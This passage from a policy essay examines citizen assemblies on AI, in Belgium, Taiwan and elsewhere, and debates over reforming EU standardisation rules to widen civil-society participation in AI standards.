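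Drawing names at random prevents officials and organisations from choosing the members, but officials still choose the question, the date and the experts. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, describe how much those choices can matter. They attended every session of a panel on AI that Belgium held while it chaired the Council of the EU. Sixty Belgian citizens met over three weekends between February and April 2024, after negotiators had agreed the AI Act. The panel was meant to inspire the EU's next five-year agenda.

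More than 40 experts took part in the panel, mostly from research, consulting and business, but trade unions and digital rights groups were absent. The early sessions produced much criticism of AI, and the organisers changed the experts for the last session to "re-balance" it. The panel's economic proposals called for private investment, low taxes and partnerships between government and business, much as EU policy already did. Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", meaning that officials use a panel to make a settled policy look like the public's choice.

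The evidence about how the organisers ran the panel is strong, although the researchers could follow only the French-speaking working groups. The evidence is weaker on whether other experts would have led the citizens to different conclusions, since many Belgians may want investment in AI anyway. The citizens did not simply endorse EU policy. A Belgian presidency text carried by Press Club Brussels reports that they worried about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, and that EU policy did not deal with these sufficiently.

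The prime minister promised to "continue the work", according to the Permanent Representation of Belgium to the EU's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. It is hard to check whether he did, because the panel's nine messages give a general direction rather than specific measures, according to *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* by Missions Publiques, the firm that helped to run the panel. An earlier EU panel on virtual worlds was more specific. Its 150 members made 23 recommendations in 2023, but Petit and Oleart found that the Commission's policy paper cited them mainly where they supported its own arguments.

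Taiwan has a better claim to have acted on a panel's advice about AI. *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, by its Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes sending 200,000 random text messages and choosing participants to match the population by age, sex and region. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online to discuss how large platforms should use AI against false information. Twelve of the 44 groups consisted of people who work in the digital industry. Some participants preferred to let platforms regulate themselves, while others wanted strict standards and heavy fines.

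The ministry wrote that the results "correspond" to a draft law against fraud, which made platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements and required them to disclose deepfakes in advertising. The cabinet approved the draft on 9 May, about seven weeks after the assembly, according to the Taipei Times' *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*. Wang reported for Focus Taiwan that parliament passed it in July, with fines of up to NT$100 million for platforms. The assembly came early enough to have influenced the draft. But the ministry is judging its own consultation and does not compare the draft with an earlier one, and officials writing a fraud law would probably have covered fraudulent advertisements without the assembly.

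Other panels have yet to reach that stage. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports 20 proposals from 40 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland, who met in November 2025. A university centre organised that assembly, so its proposals have no obvious route into law. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent assembly in Britain, and an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one for Ireland in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

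Such assemblies would be easier to judge if governments promised to respond to their recommendations. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a model design for a British assembly of 100 people in which the government commits in advance to respond publicly to the main recommendations. Ministers could still reject them, but they would have to do so publicly.

Even a well-run assembly may include almost no one affected by a particular system. If tenant-screening software had kept one adult in fifty from renting a home, a panel of 60 drawn from the whole population would include about one of them. Such a panel is a reasonable way to learn what trade-offs the public would accept to make screening fairer. To learn how the software fails, the city would do better with a panel chosen at random from people whom landlords have refused.

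### Proposals to change the rules

Most of Aaronson and Moreno's eight recommendations would widen participation, for example by teaching people about AI, advertising consultations better, holding regular online town halls and reaching under-represented groups. One is for governments to be responsive to what people say. That one probably matters most, because large numbers of comments did little to sway agencies in American rulemaking.

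The most detailed plan for standards is ANEC and BEUC's *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024). ANEC and BEUC want to amend the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation and rename it. Their plan would:

- forbid harmonised standards to define or interpret ethical values and fundamental rights, or to deal with religion, ideology or matters that unions and employers negotiate;
- have the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board check, before the Commission proposes a law that relies on standards, that its requirements are precise enough;
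- create a new board with wider expertise to help the Commission check draft standards against EU law;
- make harmonised standards free to read;
- give organisations such as ANEC better funding and the right to chair a technical committee;
- let the Commission name further civil society groups in each request for standards, with free access if they contribute actively.

The summary of demands includes the right to chair a committee but not the right to vote in one. The most important part of the plan is the limit on what standards may cover. The proposed AI Act told providers to examine their data for possible biases without defining bias, which left the definition to committees where consumers have no vote. Under the plan, Parliament and the Council would have to decide such questions themselves. Consumer groups have allies with votes in Parliament, so the limit might help them more than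 extra committee seats would. The limit would not guarantee good answers, because lawmakers who cannot agree often choose vague wording.

ANEC has since softened its position. In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC supports amendments that strengthen the system without overhauling it. It still wants clearer requests from the Commission and a permanent group of experts from several fields to assess standards.

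In October 2026, the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one on standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Adach wrote for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology and welcomed the proposal. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the proposal would strengthen the duties of European and national standards bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part effectively. The proposal would also introduce transparency requirements, deadlines for standards that the Commission requests, and free access to standards written under EU law. The Parliament and the Council have yet to amend or adopt it.

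Of the six tests, the proposal does best on access, but free access to finished standards does not let outsiders read drafts in time to change them. EUbusiness mentions no new vote for civil society. The proposal would also let companies rely on interim documents until the full standard is finished, and let other standards organisations contribute in urgent cases. Both changes could move important choices to places where consumer and worker groups have no established rights. In July 2025, ECOS had asked that any alternative route be inclusive and serve only as a fallback.

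The proposal names small firms, but they are not satisfied either. SMEunited, their European association, argues in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal risks reducing their role to supporting EU legislation. On 3 December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation.

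Corporate Europe Observatory has pressed for balanced membership in the committees. Such a rule would depend on how members are classified. The two counts of JTC 21's members differed partly because one grouped consultants with companies. A limit on industry seats would therefore achieve little unless experts had to disclose their employers and consultants their clients. Balancing the experts would also not change the national votes.

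### Autonomy, expertise and delay

Industry's main reply is that standards work because private experts write them. *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argues that separating lawmaking from standards writing lets industry keep up with innovation. ANEC and BEUC also want that separation, but they and DIGITALEUROPE disagree about whether AI standards respect it, since a committee that decides how much bias is acceptable is arguably making law.

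The case for autonomy is strongest for standards that companies write for their own purposes and weaker for harmonised standards, because those have legal effect. The proposed limits also have a precedent within the profession, since ANEC and BEUC took their list partly from a standard in which DIN, Germany's national standards body, sets out principles for its own work.

Removing company engineers would mean a serious loss of technical expertise, and the Commission already blames a shortage of experts for much of JTC 21's delay. But ANEC and BEUC ask for additional participants and closer review, neither of which would displace engineers. A strict quota would, particularly in a small national committee, where the easiest way to reach the right proportions may be to turn company experts away. Disclosure rules would drive away fewer experts, although some consultants might leave rather than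 name their clients.

Delay is the objection with the most political support. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* reports that the Commission includes slow standard-setting in its "Terrible Ten", a list of the ten worst barriers in the single market. At a hearing recorded in EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a Commission official described the revision as a core element of the Commission's competitiveness plan. The Commission expects its measures to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

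That target makes the new duties on participation harder to meet. If the work on a standard stays the same, finishing it in four years instead of six raises each expert's monthly load by half. A company can assign another employee, but ETUC has few experts to spare. Shorter deadlines without more money would push out the groups that the same proposal requires standards bodies to include. ANEC accepts that timely standards matter but insists that faster work must not make the process less inclusive.

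More participants usually mean more meetings, but other things cause delay too. American companies' push for ISO/IEC 42001 held up JTC 21 for more than a year.
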